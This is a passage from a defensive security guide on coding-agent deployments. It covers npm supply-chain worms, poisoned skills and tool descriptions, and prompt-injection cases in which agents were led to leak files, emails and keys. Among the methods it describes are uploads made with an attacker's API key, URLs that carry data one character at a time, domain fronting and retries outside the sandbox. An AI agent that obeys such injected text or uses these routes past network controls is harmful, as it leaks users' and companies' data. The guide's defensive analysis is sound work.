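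A company should treat a change to one of these files at least as seriously as a change to its release software, and a named employee should have to approve it. The agent should not be able to edit them. According to OpenAI, Codex in its default local mode makes the .codex and .agents folders read-only where they already exist. The read-only setting makes it harder for an agent that has followed an injection to leave instructions for the next session, but it doesn't stop a colleague from accepting a stranger's change to the same folder.

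The simplest rule for other people's repositories is to remove the agent's configuration files before the agent opens the copy. This also removes some useful instructions, such as how to run the tests, which an employee may have to write again.

### Tool servers and skills that change after approval

A tool server sends the agent a description of each tool it offers, and the model uses these descriptions to decide which tool to call. Whoever runs the server can therefore add text to the model's input before the agent uses any tool. If the server runs on the provider's computers, the provider can also change a description without the company downloading anything.

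Approval prompts may depend on these descriptions too. OpenAI says that Codex can ask for approval when a connected tool's description declares side effects, and always asks when the description marks the tool as destructive. This works well when providers are honest and careful, but a hostile provider could leave the warning out.

The company can save each tool's description when it approves a server, compare the descriptions at the start of each session and suspend the server if any differ. This will catch a rewritten description, but not a tool whose behaviour changes while its description stays the same. To control behaviour, the company has to run its own copy of the server, fixed at one version. Even then, a server that fetches tickets or web pages will pass on whatever text they contain.

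Skills, which are instructions and sometimes scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task, have the same problem. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers copied existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. A reviewer who checked a copy before the attackers changed it might have found nothing wrong.

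Keeping a reviewed copy of each skill in the company's own repository is safer because the copy changes only when someone commits a change. Anthropic supports this in its cloud sessions. A repository's settings can also name add-ons called plugins. Claude Code installs these from an online marketplace at the start of each session, so the agent may receive a newer version than the one the company reviewed.

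### Two stages in Codex cloud

Codex cloud restricts network access only after the setup stage. During setup, scripts download packages and can use stored secrets, such as the password to a private registry. Codex removes those secrets before the agent's stage.

Removing the secrets after setup protects them from anything the agent reads later. If a README tricks the agent into looking for the registry password, the agent won't find it. But setup installs packages while the secrets are still present and internet access is unrestricted, so a malicious install script could steal them and send them anywhere.

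The protection also depends on how developers store each credential. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex Cloud Environments* that environment variables, named settings that programs can read, stay available to the agent for the whole task. A developer who saves a key as an ordinary variable instead of a secret therefore gives the agent access to it.

Some newer designs keep credentials out of both stages. In its documentation for hosted agents, OpenAI recommends a vault that keeps the real values outside the sandbox. For agents that run in a company's own environment, it suggests a broker, a separate service that adds the credential to approved outgoing requests. A malicious package might still misuse the broker while the package is running, but it couldn't steal the credential. Claude Code's cloud sessions similarly use a GitHub proxy that holds the user's real login and lets the agent push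 changes only to its current branch.

Codex can also reuse a finished workspace for later tasks. Vaughan describes an optional maintenance script that updates a stored workspace. Without it, Codex fetches the chosen branch but does no further setup. Reuse reduces downloads, and so the chances of picking up a bad release. But if setup ran while a malicious version was online, the package could stay in the stored workspace after the registry had removed it. After an incident, the company therefore has to delete stored workspaces as well as correct its list of packages.

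### Nx, August 2025

Nx is a build tool for JavaScript projects with about 6 million installs a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of several Nx packages on npm. In *S1ngularity*, the maintainers' account of the attack, Strumpflohner reports that a flaw in one of the project's automated workflows had let an outsider steal the token used for publishing. The npm registry accepted the releases because they came with a valid token, and nobody had tampered with npm itself.

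The packages searched each machine for sensitive data and uploaded it to public GitHub repositories. They also tried to use AI tools the victim had installed, such as Claude and Gemini. Kurmi (2025), of the security company StepSecurity, calls this the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools to search for and steal data.

A reading restriction helps little in that situation because the malware was on the developer's machine and could send an agent instructions as if they came from the developer. Settings that only an administrator can change are more useful. OpenAI requires its own staff to run Codex inside the sandbox, and users cannot override this control, so malware with an ordinary user's permissions should not be able to either.

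Strumpflohner says the malicious versions were available for four hours, while Kurmi says just over five. Even if it was only four hours, a team that installed the latest version once a day, at a random time, would have had about a 17% chance of installing during that time. An agent that did a fresh install every two hours would have been certain to install at least once.

### The npm worm of September 2025

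The next attack was a worm known as Shai-Hulud, which stole credentials from machines that installed an infected package, then used them to publish itself in more packages. Krebs on Security (2025) counted at least 187 infected packages on 16 September, including some from the security company CrowdStrike. An allowlist of publishers with a reputation for good security might well have let CrowdStrike's infected packages through.

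GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) says that GitHub learned of the worm on 14 September and removed more than 500 packages. GitHub also stopped the worm from spreading by blocking uploads that contained known traces of the malware. It calls the removal immediate but does not say how long the packages had been available.

*Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, recommended requiring phishing-resistant logins for all developers. A company can require this of its own staff, but not of the outside developers whose packages it installs.

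### The keyv worm, August 2026

In the most important case of 2026, attackers took over the keyv account and, on 4 August, used it to put a worm into keyv and related packages, including the two that ESLint relies on. The worm then spread to other publishers' packages, as happened in September 2025.

Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, counted 444 infected packages and 2,212 malicious versions in under four hours. Other counts differ because the worm was still spreading. The government advisory *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (CSA Singapore, 2026) reports more than 1,300 versions, in packages with a combined 2 billion downloads a month. Download counts overstate the number of victims. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, saw the malware run in ten environments and found 453 public repositories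 that matched the way the malware stored stolen data.

The malicious version of keyv appeared at 09:35 UTC, and npm went back to the previous version about 100 minutes later, at around 11:15. At 18:10, npm was still offering malicious versions of at least two other packages by default.

### How the defences would have done

A company can check a package's contents, its publisher or its age, and it can restrict what the package runs during installation. The three attacks are a rough test of each defence, assuming the company already had it in place and the software enforced it.

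| Defence | Nx | September 2025 worm | keyv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install only versions and hashes recorded before the attack | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Refuse packages without a valid build record | Blocks it | Depends on how each package was published | Lets it through |
| Wait a day before installing a release | Blocks it | Blocks versions removed within a day | Blocks it |
| Turn off install scripts | Blocks the code that ran on installation | Blocks the code that ran on installation | Blocks the install script, but not the hooks in the repository |
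| Install only from a mirror of reviewed versions | Blocks it unless the reviewer missed it | Same | Same |

### Fixed versions and hashes

A lockfile lists the exact version of every package in the dependency tree, usually with a cryptographic hash of each one. If the company tells the package manager to install only what the lockfile records, a new release cannot get in unnoticed. The maintenance script in Vaughan's example installs packages this way. The hash covers the README as well as the code, so neither can change without causing a hash mismatch.

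A matching hash shows that the company received the same bytes recorded in the lockfile, but not that those bytes were safe. The public record for the malicious keyv release includes its hash. A project that added keyv during those 100 minutes would have recorded the same hash in its lockfile, and any later copy of the malware would have passed the check.

A hash also covers only the package itself. The hash for keyv did not cover the program that its install script downloaded from GitHub.

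Checks are weakest when a coding agent adds or updates a package, because the agent writes a new lockfile entry and there is no earlier hash to compare with the new one. An employee should approve every change to the lockfile, including the entries for indirect packages, which can run to hundreds of lines when one package is added.

### Signatures and build records

A build record, which npm calls provenance, is a signed statement of which repository, source code version and automated workflow produced a package. Checking for one would have exposed the malicious Nx releases, which had none because the attackers published them outside the project's normal process. The maintainers noticed that the records were missing, but npm's software installed the packages anyway because it didn't require a record.

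By May 2026, attackers had found a way around checks on a package's provenance, the record of how it was built. They published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack JavaScript packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The SANS Internet Storm Center describes the attack as the first documented case of npm malware carrying valid, high-grade provenance records, and concludes that "has provenance" no longer means "not malicious".

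The keyv attackers did the same by changing the code in the maintainer's repository and letting the project's own workflow build and sign it. The record accurately named the attackers' version of the code. OSV notes that provenance "attests build integrity, not source integrity". Later that month, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten more malicious releases with valid records.

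The system that grants permission to publish packages can also have flaws. npm's trusted publishing lets a project's workflow publish without a long-lived token that someone could steal. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes a weakness in trusted publishing that exposed packages with 10 million downloads.

It is still worth refusing a package whose build record has suddenly disappeared, because that check would have stopped the Nx attack with almost no effort. Requiring a person to approve each release adds a safeguard that the build record doesn't provide. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes an option that holds each new version until a maintainer approves it using a second login factor. This might have stopped the keyv release, since the attackers seem to have worked through the maintainer's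 GitHub account without an npm token. But only a package's maintainers can turn this option on.

### Waiting before adopting a release

A waiting period blocks a malicious release if someone finds and removes it before the period ends. One day would have been enough for Nx and keyv. GitHub says that since July 2026 its update service, Dependabot, has by default waited until a release is three days old before proposing it. Security fixes are exempt, so a project doesn't stay exposed to a known flaw while it waits.

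Waiting three days would help even if everybody did it, because it gives outside researchers time to find malware, and much of the detection doesn't depend on a customer installing the package first. StepSecurity's scanners flagged the August releases within minutes, and the first public warning came 43 minutes after the keyv release. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that a known version of the worm got past npm's own scanning in September 2026 before the security company Aikido detected it.

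Dependabot's delay applies only to updates that Dependabot proposes, so the package manager needs its own delay to cover packages an agent installs directly. Robert notes that pnpm, an alternative to npm, has had a 24-hour delay by default since version 11, while npm added a similar option in February 2026 but left it off by default.

No practical delay will catch every malicious package. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes a campaign that had published eight malicious packages since August 2023. Waiting three days doesn't protect against a package that goes unnoticed for months.

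Hostile text may go unnoticed for even longer. Registries removed the worst of the malware within hours, but most of the injections that Nakibly and Babo found in GitHub issues and comments were still online in November 2026. A README can mislead an agent without containing malicious code that a scanner could find, and a human reader may see only odd advice. A package's age is therefore weaker evidence that its text is safe than that its code is safe.

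### An internal mirror

An internal mirror is a registry that the company runs itself. The agent installs packages from the mirror, and the public registry comes off the allowlist. This also removes one place where the agent could publish private data. OpenAI's published sample of its own network rules automatically allows a Microsoft login address and OpenAI's own domains, but no public registry. OpenAI's preset list for customers includes many public registries.

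A mirror counts as a reviewed set only if it blocks each version until someone has approved it. Many companies instead run a mirror that fetches any package the first time someone requests it, then keeps the copy. This speeds up installation and protects against deletions, but such a mirror would have fetched the malicious keyv like any other release.

Reviewing every package in a project's dependency tree takes about 67 hours if there are 400 packages and each takes ten minutes. If the company wants new versions of 20 of them each week, reviewing those takes a little over three hours a week. A waiting period and an automatic comparison with the previous version can reduce that weekly time.

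Comparing a release with the previous version works well for detecting this kind of malware. Likhith compared the malicious keyv release with the preceding test version and found only two new files and an altered settings file. One of the new files was a scrambled program of about 700 kilobytes. A data-storage package does not need such a file, so a reviewer could reject the release without understanding the program.

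Comparing versions is less effective against an author who has planned ahead, because there is nothing to compare the first version with, and a large legitimate update gives an attacker many places to hide a change. The mirror also slows the agent down, because the agent has to stop and ask for any package that isn't there. Developers who wait two days for each approval will look for a way around the mirror.

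### Text that passes every check

A package can have the right hash, a valid build record, a year of use without problems and a place in the mirror, and still contain instructions that an agent should not follow. The author may not be hostile. For example, a README might contain an instruction to turn off a security setting during installation, which is bad advice for a person and worse for an agent that follows it without asking. The checks don't catch such instructions unless the reviewer reads the text with an agent in mind.

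Attackers have started to look for such weaknesses. Amazon says they are "beginning to probe AI-based code systems" (quoted in Udinmwen, 2026, *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*).

A company can reduce how much of this text the agent sees. Most packages work without their README files, so a setup script can delete them once the package manager has checked the hashes. The agent needs documentation for only a few packages, and an employee can review it and copy it into the company's own repository. Reading the instructions for ten packages takes a morning, while reading them for 400 would take weeks. The agent will still see error messages and code comments, which it needs for fixing bugs.

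## Limiting where the agent can send data

A coding agent has to read tickets and error messages, so some hostile text will probably reach it even if the company checks every source. Limiting where the agent can send data can still prevent theft, as long as attackers can't read what arrives at the approved destinations.

### A domain list under test

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) provides the best experimental evidence for domain lists. The researchers gave an agent a secret key and asked it to summarise a web page containing instructions to send the key to a server they controlled. They ran the attack 30 times against each defence.

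| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send the key | Runs in which data reached the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Tags that mark the page as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| A prompt telling the model never to follow instructions from web pages | 67% | 67% |
| The tags and the prompt together | 57% | 57% |
| A list of four approved domains | 100% | 0% |

With the domain list on, the agent tried to send the key in all 30 runs and failed every time. The list is ordinary code that compares the destination with four names and gives the same answer each time, so the small sample hardly matters here, even though 30 failures alone can't rule out a true success rate of up to about 10%. Whether a model follows instructions varies from run to run, so the 67% for the stricter prompt could easily be 50% or 80% in a larger test.

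The choice of attacker's domain matters much more. Lan and colleagues picked one that no reasonable allowlist would include, so they showed that a list blocks unlisted destinations but did not test whether an attacker could use a listed one. They warn that hacked sites, subdomain takeovers and redirects could make that possible.

The set-up also favoured the attacker. The agent ran on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, and the key was visible in its context. Stronger models resist injection far more often. Willison reports a test commissioned by Anthropic in which none of 720 injection attempts worked against three Claude models in Claude Code's auto mode, which automates many of the approvals users would otherwise give. The 67% figure is therefore a poor guide to current models. The result for the allowlist should still hold for them, because the list works the same way whichever model the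 agent runs on.

A domain allowlist is worth having even when the model resists attacks well. Anthropic notes that any probabilistic defence misses some attacks. Willison wants more independent confirmation of the auto mode result, and doubts that any version of auto mode could catch a malicious package when installing it looks like a normal part of running the tests. An allowlist could stop such a package from sending data to an unlisted server if the package's traffic has to go through the proxy.

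Lan and colleagues also ran a larger experiment without defences, in which data leaked in 88% of 480 runs. In 95% of those leaks, the agent's reply to the user looked harmless. In half of the runs, the page contained instructions to split the key into four pieces and send them separately. Splitting the key made the attack less reliable but harder to spot. The first request contained sensitive data in 26% of those runs, compared with 97% when the agent sent the key whole. A filter that searches each request for secrets might miss a piece of the key, but a domain list blocks requests based on their destination, regardless of how much of the key they contain.

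Two filters that inspected the content of requests also let nothing through, but these results are hard to interpret. The agent tried to send the key in only 23% of runs with one filter and in none with the other. Because a filter acts after the model has written its request, it shouldn't change how often the model tries. Another check blocked addresses containing words such as "collect", a word that happened to be in the attacker's address.

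### Approved addresses that an attacker could read

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for everyday office work, runs commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the user's own. The machine can contact only a short list of domains. One is api.anthropic.com, which programs use to send requests to Anthropic's models and store files. It looks like the safest entry on the list because it belongs to Anthropic.

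But anyone can open an Anthropic account, and an uploaded file goes to whichever account's key comes with the request. *Claude Pirate*, an October 2025 post on the security blog Embrace The Red, showed how an attacker could exploit the same gap in Claude's chat product at the time. Injected instructions can include the attacker's key, so the agent uploads the user's files to the attacker's account, up to 30 megabytes at a time. The default setting was called "Package managers only", so most administrators would not have expected it to allow such uploads. Anthropic closed the vulnerability report within an hour as out of scope, then acknowledged five days later that this was a mistake.

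The gap was still open in January 2026, when PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed the same attack working in Cowork two days after its release. In the demonstration, a user asks Cowork to analyse a folder of property documents using an instruction file from the internet. Hidden text in that file causes Cowork to upload a loan estimate containing partial social security numbers to the attacker's account, without anyone having to approve the upload.

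InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic closed the gap with a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only that machine's session token, so a request with an attacker's key fails. Embrace The Red had suggested a similar remedy in October. InfoQ concludes more generally that approving a domain gives the agent every function it can reach through that domain.

The fix seems to cover only one entry on the allowlist. According to Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork*, the proxy that inspects traffic decrypts only what goes to Anthropic's own address. Traffic to GitHub, npm and PyPI (the main registry of Python packages) stays encrypted, so the proxy can't check whose login a request carries. The agent might therefore still be able to send data out with an attacker's GitHub token, though it no longer can with an attacker's Anthropic key.

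Superhuman's allowlist included docs.google.com, where anyone can create a Google Form, so an attacker could use a form to collect data. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* reports that the assistant leaked parts of more than 40 emails in a single reply, and that the user never had to open the malicious email. PromptArmor reported the flaw on a Friday night in December 2025, and Superhuman turned off the vulnerable features on Monday. The assistant could also open any web address while searching the web, so data could still have leaked that way if docs.google.com had been removed from the browser's list. A few months later, PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* described OpenAI's agent also sending emails to an attacker's Google Form, a flaw OpenAI has since fixed.

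The third product, Google's coding tool Antigravity, came with a list of sites that its browser could open. The default list included webhook.site, which gives anyone a web address and shows them every request sent to it. Programmers use the site for debugging, but it is also well suited to collecting stolen data. In PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, hidden text in an online guide gets the agent to send login keys and code to an address on that site. PromptArmor did not report the flaw to Google before publishing, because Google had already said it knew of such risks. Willison notes that Google listed data theft through the browser agent as a known issue it was working to fix.

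| Product | Approved entry that failed | Who could read the data there | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | api.anthropic.com | The owner of the account whose key came with the request | Accept only the machine's own session token |
| Superhuman | docs.google.com | Anyone who had made the form | Turn off the vulnerable features, then release patches over the next five weeks |
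| Google Antigravity | webhook.site | Anyone who had created the address | Warn users and list the problem as a known issue |

The Cowork remedy is the best one to copy for a service that the agent has to use. It lets the agent reach the service, but only through the user's own account. The proxy that holds the user's GitHub login in Claude Code's cloud sessions works similarly. The agent doesn't need webhook.site, so a company should take it off the allowlist.

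### Data that moves on after it arrives

Data can reach an attacker even if its first destination is private. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email to the user's own inbox without approval. Willison explains that these emails could contain images from outside websites. When the user opened an email, the image addresses could carry data to an attacker, as in EchoLeak. That data could include links that let anyone download the user's files from OneDrive.

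A search tool can also send data out. Willison describes an attack on Notion's agent in which hidden text in a PDF got the agent to put customer data into a web address and give that address to its search tool as a query. The tool accepted addresses as well as search terms, so the data went to the attacker's server. If a vendor runs the search tool on its own machines, the request does not pass through the proxy of the company using the agent.

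Another problem is redirects, which are replies that tell a program to go to another address. Some sites have open redirects, links that forward the visitor to any address written into them. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* reported one on claude.com in March 2026. A tool that checks only the first address may approve a link on a trusted site and then send data to an attacker's server. A proxy that checks every connection prevents this, because following the redirect requires a new connection to a different host.

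That proxy can't stop a relay, meaning an approved service that contacts other addresses itself. The program sends its only request to the approved host, and the service makes the second request from its own servers. The Microsoft Teams service in EchoLeak was a relay. Anthropic's changes to Cowork also addressed this risk. InfoQ reports that the new proxy blocks headers that could make Anthropic's service fetch other addresses.

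For each approved destination, the company has to find out whether the service forwards messages, loads images or fetches addresses on request. Vendors' documentation usually covers the first two. Address fetching is harder to find out about because a service may do it only for a minor feature such as link previews.

### Wildcards and shared hosting

A wildcard entry covers every name under a domain, so it is safe only if one organisation controls all of those names. Developers often approve everything under amazonaws.com or Microsoft's blob.core.windows.net because the agent needs one storage account there. PromptArmor points out that any customer of these services, including an attacker, can create a matching name.

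Approving only the full hostname of the company's own storage account removes most of this risk and takes almost no effort. This doesn't work if the cloud provider puts the customer's name in the path, after the hostname, because then all customers share one hostname. In that case, the company needs a proxy that checks the whole address.

Wildcards over a vendor's own domain can fail too. Google's chatbot Bard could load images only from addresses under google.com. But Google lets users run small programs at script.google.com, and Willison writes in *Hacking Google Bard* that an attacker could use one to collect data from a user's documents. Google said it had fixed the problem.

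Web developers ran into the same problem years earlier. A content security policy, the kind of browser rule that failed in ForcedLeak and Superhuman, can also list the domains from which a page may run scripts. *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum et al., 2016) surveyed these policies across the web and found that most policies meant to restrict scripts could not stop an attacker from running one. A common reason was that an approved domain also hosted something that would run an attacker's code. The paper recommended marking each approved script with a one-time code instead of listing approved domains.

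The study was about hostile scripts, not stolen data, but both problems arise because a large domain offers more functions than the person approving it has in mind. Approving individual items avoids this but requires many more decisions.

### Why read-only requests still leak

Some products let an administrator limit the agent to GET requests, the type browsers use to open a page. Submitting a form or uploading a file normally takes a POST request, so this limit seems to let the agent read but not send data.

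However, a GET request still sends the server an address, and as dyb points out in *The Read-Only Lie*, the path in that address can carry private data. Google Forms and webhook.site both store data sent this way, so blocking POST would not have prevented the Superhuman or Antigravity leaks.

A single web address can carry the most valuable secrets. Claude's web-fetching tool, for instance, refuses addresses of more than 250 characters, but many access keys would fit within that limit several times over. By contrast, stealing a 30,000-character contract would take 150 requests if each address held 200 characters of data, and that many should stand out in a log.

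Blocking POST is still worthwhile on sites that follow the usual convention. For example, an agent limited to GET requests can't create a public repository on GitHub or publish a package on npm. The limit also breaks some legitimate work, because git, the program that copies repositories, normally uses a POST request even to download code over the web. A company can avoid this problem by copying the repository before the agent starts.

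Blocking POST requests therefore supplements the allowlist. It removes most of the ways to publish data on a site whose operator is honest and keeps its request logs private, but almost none on a site where an attacker can see incoming requests.

### Approving exact addresses

OpenAI has moved ChatGPT from judging domains to judging individual web addresses. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) gives two reasons for not relying on a list of trusted sites. First, a trusted site can redirect the agent to an untrusted one. Second, people use far more sites than a list can hold, so a strict list produces frequent warnings that users learn to click through.

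Good evidence supports the second reason. Willison describes a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which 1,053 paid developers worked with a coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Anthropic was making the case for auto mode, and people may take less care in a paid test than with their employer's data. Even so, a company that relies on its staff to stop leaks by reading warnings should expect many leaks to get through.

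ChatGPT now opens an address automatically only if a web crawler has already recorded that exact address. The crawler explores the public web as a search engine does and has no access to users' conversations. If the address isn't in the crawler's index, ChatGPT either looks for another site or warns the user before opening it.

The rule works because attackers have to publish an address before the crawler can record it, and at that point they don't know the secret. To receive a four-digit PIN in a single request, an attacker would need 10,000 addresses in the index, one for each possible PIN. For a 20-character key made of lowercase letters and digits, the attacker would need 36^20 addresses, or about 10^31.

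An attacker needs far fewer addresses if the agent sends data one character at a time. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* describes how researchers at the security company Radware got around an earlier ChatGPT rule this way, with a prepared link for each letter and digit. The new rule requires all of those links to be in the index. But Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* notes that a larger website probably already has the 36 indexed pages needed. OpenAI acknowledges this weakness in its technical paper.

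The amount that can leak depends on the number of requests. If the agent makes k requests, and each goes to one of N addresses whose visits the attacker can see, the number of different messages it can send is:

N^k

With 36 addresses, sending the 20-character key takes 20 requests. If the company allows only three requests per task, the agent can send one of 36^3 = 46,656 messages. That is far too few to convey the key, but a message could still identify the user's employer from a long list. An exact-address check therefore works best with a low limit on requests.

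Embrace The Red also suggests refusing to open the same address twice in a session, or reusing the first copy of a page for a few minutes. Either would disrupt a simple letter-by-letter scheme, because the agent has to request the same page again whenever a letter repeats. The blog also expresses doubt that every OpenAI product will apply the check. ChatGPT's apps for Macs and iPhones lacked an earlier version of it.

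OpenAI claims only that the check stops the agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address. A page that passes may still contain false or hostile text, and the agent may act on it. The check also suits public web pages better than company systems. A public index should not contain the company's wiki pages and is unlikely to contain the results of a new search on a documentation site, so an agent that needs these needs separate rules for them.

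In June 2026, OpenAI also began offering ordinary ChatGPT users an optional Lockdown Mode that limits outgoing requests more strictly. Willison welcomes it because it appears to rely on fixed rules rather than a model's judgement. But he infers from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker. OpenAI's head of security says the mode is for people at elevated risk and makes the product less useful.

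### The gap in Claude's web-fetching rule

Claude's web-fetching tool has a comparable rule that needs no index of the web. In the chat product, the tool can open an address only if the user typed that exact address or Claude's search tool returned it. The surrounding program refuses any other address, so Claude can't put private data into a new address and open it.

*How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) describes a hole that Ayush Paul found. The tool could also open links on pages it had already fetched, and whoever writes a page chooses its links. Paul built a fake coffee-shop website with links for the letters of the alphabet, and Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer by following them one letter at a time. The site showed these links only to Claude's fetching tool, so a person who checked it in an ordinary browser would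 have seen nothing wrong.

Anthropic said it had already identified the problem internally. By mid-July 2026, the company had fixed it by stopping the tool from following links on the pages it fetches.

The original rule failed because an attacker could add to the set of permitted addresses during the task. OpenAI's index is less vulnerable to this because an attacker has to wait for the crawler to record each new address. Claude's search results could in principle serve the same purpose as the links, but the attacker would first have to get a suitable set of pages to appear in them.

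The fix makes Claude less useful for reading documentation, because Claude can no longer open a chapter linked from a manual's contents page unless a search returns that chapter or the user supplies its address. This loss seems acceptable for a chat assistant that remembers personal details, but a company whose agent has no private data might reasonably prefer to let the agent follow links.

Developers who build their own agents with the tool should also check which sources of addresses the current version accepts. Before the repair, Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation said that the developer version accepted addresses from earlier fetches, user messages and the results of the developer's own tools. When the tool came out in September 2025, Willison pointed out that many programs paste outside text into the user's message. An address in a stranger's email may then count as one that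 the user supplied, so developers should keep outside text out of that message.

The same documentation acknowledges that some risk remains and recommends limiting the number of fetches, restricting the tool to safe domains or turning it off. The fetch limit is easy to overlook because it has no default. If a developer never sets it, k in the formula is unlimited.

### Narrowing the example deployment's destinations

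PromptArmor's guide suggests several questions to ask before approving a destination. They include whether the service gives its users addresses they can monitor, whether it accepts uploads with an attacker's key, and whether the agent could submit data to a place that an attacker controls. A "yes" to any of them means that the hostname alone is too broad. For the software company's coding agent, the answers might lead to these rules:

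| Destination | How an outsider could read what arrives | Narrower rule |
|---|---|---|
| Internal wiki | Guests can read the pages in their assigned space | The agent writes only in spaces without guests |
| Issue tracker | Customers receive staff comments by email | The agent writes only comments that staff alone can see |
| github.com | Anyone can read a public repository | The agent pushes only to one branch of a named private repository, with a login that the proxy supplies |
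| Package registry | Anyone can download a published package | The agent uses the internal mirror and can't publish to it |
| Documentation site | The operator, or an intruder, can read the request logs | The agent uses a reviewed copy |

Under these rules, the agent contacts no public site except GitHub, where it can write only to the company's own repository. It can still do most of its job, so this is a better tradeoff than closing every source to outsiders. Setting up the rules takes some work because a plain domain list can't enforce the ones for the wiki, the tracker or GitHub. Enforcing those requires the right permissions on the agent's accounts and a proxy that can identify which repository a request concerns.

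The company also has to stop its own pages from leaking data. If the agent writes a comment containing an image from an outside server, a colleague's browser will request that image when it displays the comment, as happened with the emails in Copilot Cowork. That request comes from the colleague's computer, so it bypasses the agent's proxy. The wiki, the tracker and the window where developers read the agent's replies should therefore show images only from the company's own storage.

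## Enforcing the list and testing that it holds

Narrow rules for the wiki, the tracker and GitHub protect the company only if every agent request passes through software that enforces them. Even if the list in the settings file is correct, some of the agent's tools may bypass it. The proxy may also have a defect, or a developer may have added a site to finish a task.

### Mapping every route in and out

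Claude Code's sandbox covers the shell commands the agent runs and any processes they start. Its web and file tools follow separate permission rules. According to Anthropic's sandbox guide, hooks and tool servers that run on the user's machine have the user's full access. A company could therefore block a site for shell commands while a tool server still reads from it.

Some shell commands also run outside the sandbox. Users can exclude programs that don't work inside it, such as Docker, and Claude Code then runs them without the proxy. Claude may also retry a command outside the sandbox after it fails inside. The user normally has to approve the retry, but a rule that lets a program run without asking also approves its retries. If a developer allows every use of curl, a common download program, curl can reach domains that aren't on the list when Claude retries a failed command outside the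 sandbox.

On Windows, Claude Code's sandbox runs only inside a Linux environment. By default, if the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it. A company that sends the same settings to everyone could therefore have a working sandbox on its Macs and none on its Windows laptops. A separate setting makes Claude Code exit instead of running commands unsandboxed.

For an agent running in Claude Code on a developer's machine, the map might look like this:

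| Route | What limits it | What the reviewer should check |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands and the programs they start | The sandbox's domain list | Whether the sandbox is running on every machine |
| Commands excluded from the sandbox or retried outside it | Approval rules | Which programs users have excluded or allowed to run without asking |
| Page fetching and web search | Permission rules | Whether those rules match the domain list |
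| Tool servers on the machine | The server's own settings and login | Every site and system the server contacts |
| Hooks and helper programs | Nothing in the sandbox | Who can edit them |
| Control of the screen | A prompt for each app | Whether the agent needs it at all |

A company can avoid much of this work by running Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, this puts one boundary around the whole process, including its file tools, hooks and tool servers. It takes more effort to set up, and because Claude Code doesn't require a container, the company also needs device-management software to stop developers from starting it outside one.

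GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a firewall of this kind for agents in automated workflows. The firewall sends web traffic from the agent, its tool servers and any containers the agent starts through one proxy. If the proxy crashes, connections fail instead of going around it. Someone with full control of the host machine could still remove the firewall rules, but GitHub accepts that risk because that person could already read the secrets on the machine.

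A single boundary doesn't cover requests that an online search service makes from its own machines, so the map has to include every outside service that can fetch content for the agent.

### What a hostname check can see

When a program opens an encrypted connection, it usually sends the hostname unencrypted and encrypts everything after that. A proxy that checks only hostnames, as Claude Code's does by default, forwards the rest without reading it.

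A program chooses which site name it gives the proxy. Large hosting networks serve many websites from the same machines, so a malicious program can sometimes name an approved site and then request a different one inside the encrypted connection. This is called domain fronting, and Anthropic warns that it could let code in Claude Code's sandbox reach hosts that aren't on the list.

A proxy can instead decrypt the traffic, check the full address and encrypt it again. The company needs this to enforce a rule such as "only this repository". However, programs that accept only one particular certificate will stop working, and anyone who steals the proxy's key could impersonate other websites to the agent. GitHub's firewall, which offers decryption as an option, limits the risk of impersonation by creating a new key for each session and making only the agent's container trust it.

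A setting that decrypts traffic may not also inspect it. Claude Code has an experimental decryption setting, but its purpose is to let the proxy insert login details, and Anthropic says it adds no content filtering. A company can send traffic through its own inspecting proxy instead, but Claude Code's domain list then stops applying to that traffic. Unless the administrator copies the list into the new proxy, the agent's traffic through it is no longer restricted to approved domains.

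Domain-name lookups need their own check because one of the Agentforce attacks used them to send data out. GitHub's firewall allows lookups only through trusted servers (Google's by default), and GitHub presents this as protection against data theft. This stops the agent from contacting an attacker's lookup server directly, but data can still leak through a trusted server. The name being looked up can contain private data, and if it is in the attacker's domain, the trusted server normally sends it to that domain's own name server.

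### Defects and misconfiguration

In December 2025, GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* recorded a flaw in the open-source package Anthropic uses for Claude Code's sandbox. If the settings contained no allowed domains, the package did not properly enforce the network restriction, so an administrator who approved no sites could have had less protection than one who approved a single site. Version 0.0.16 fixed the flaw.

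A test with one approved domain on the list could easily have missed this. The company has to test the exact settings its agents use, including an empty list if they have one.

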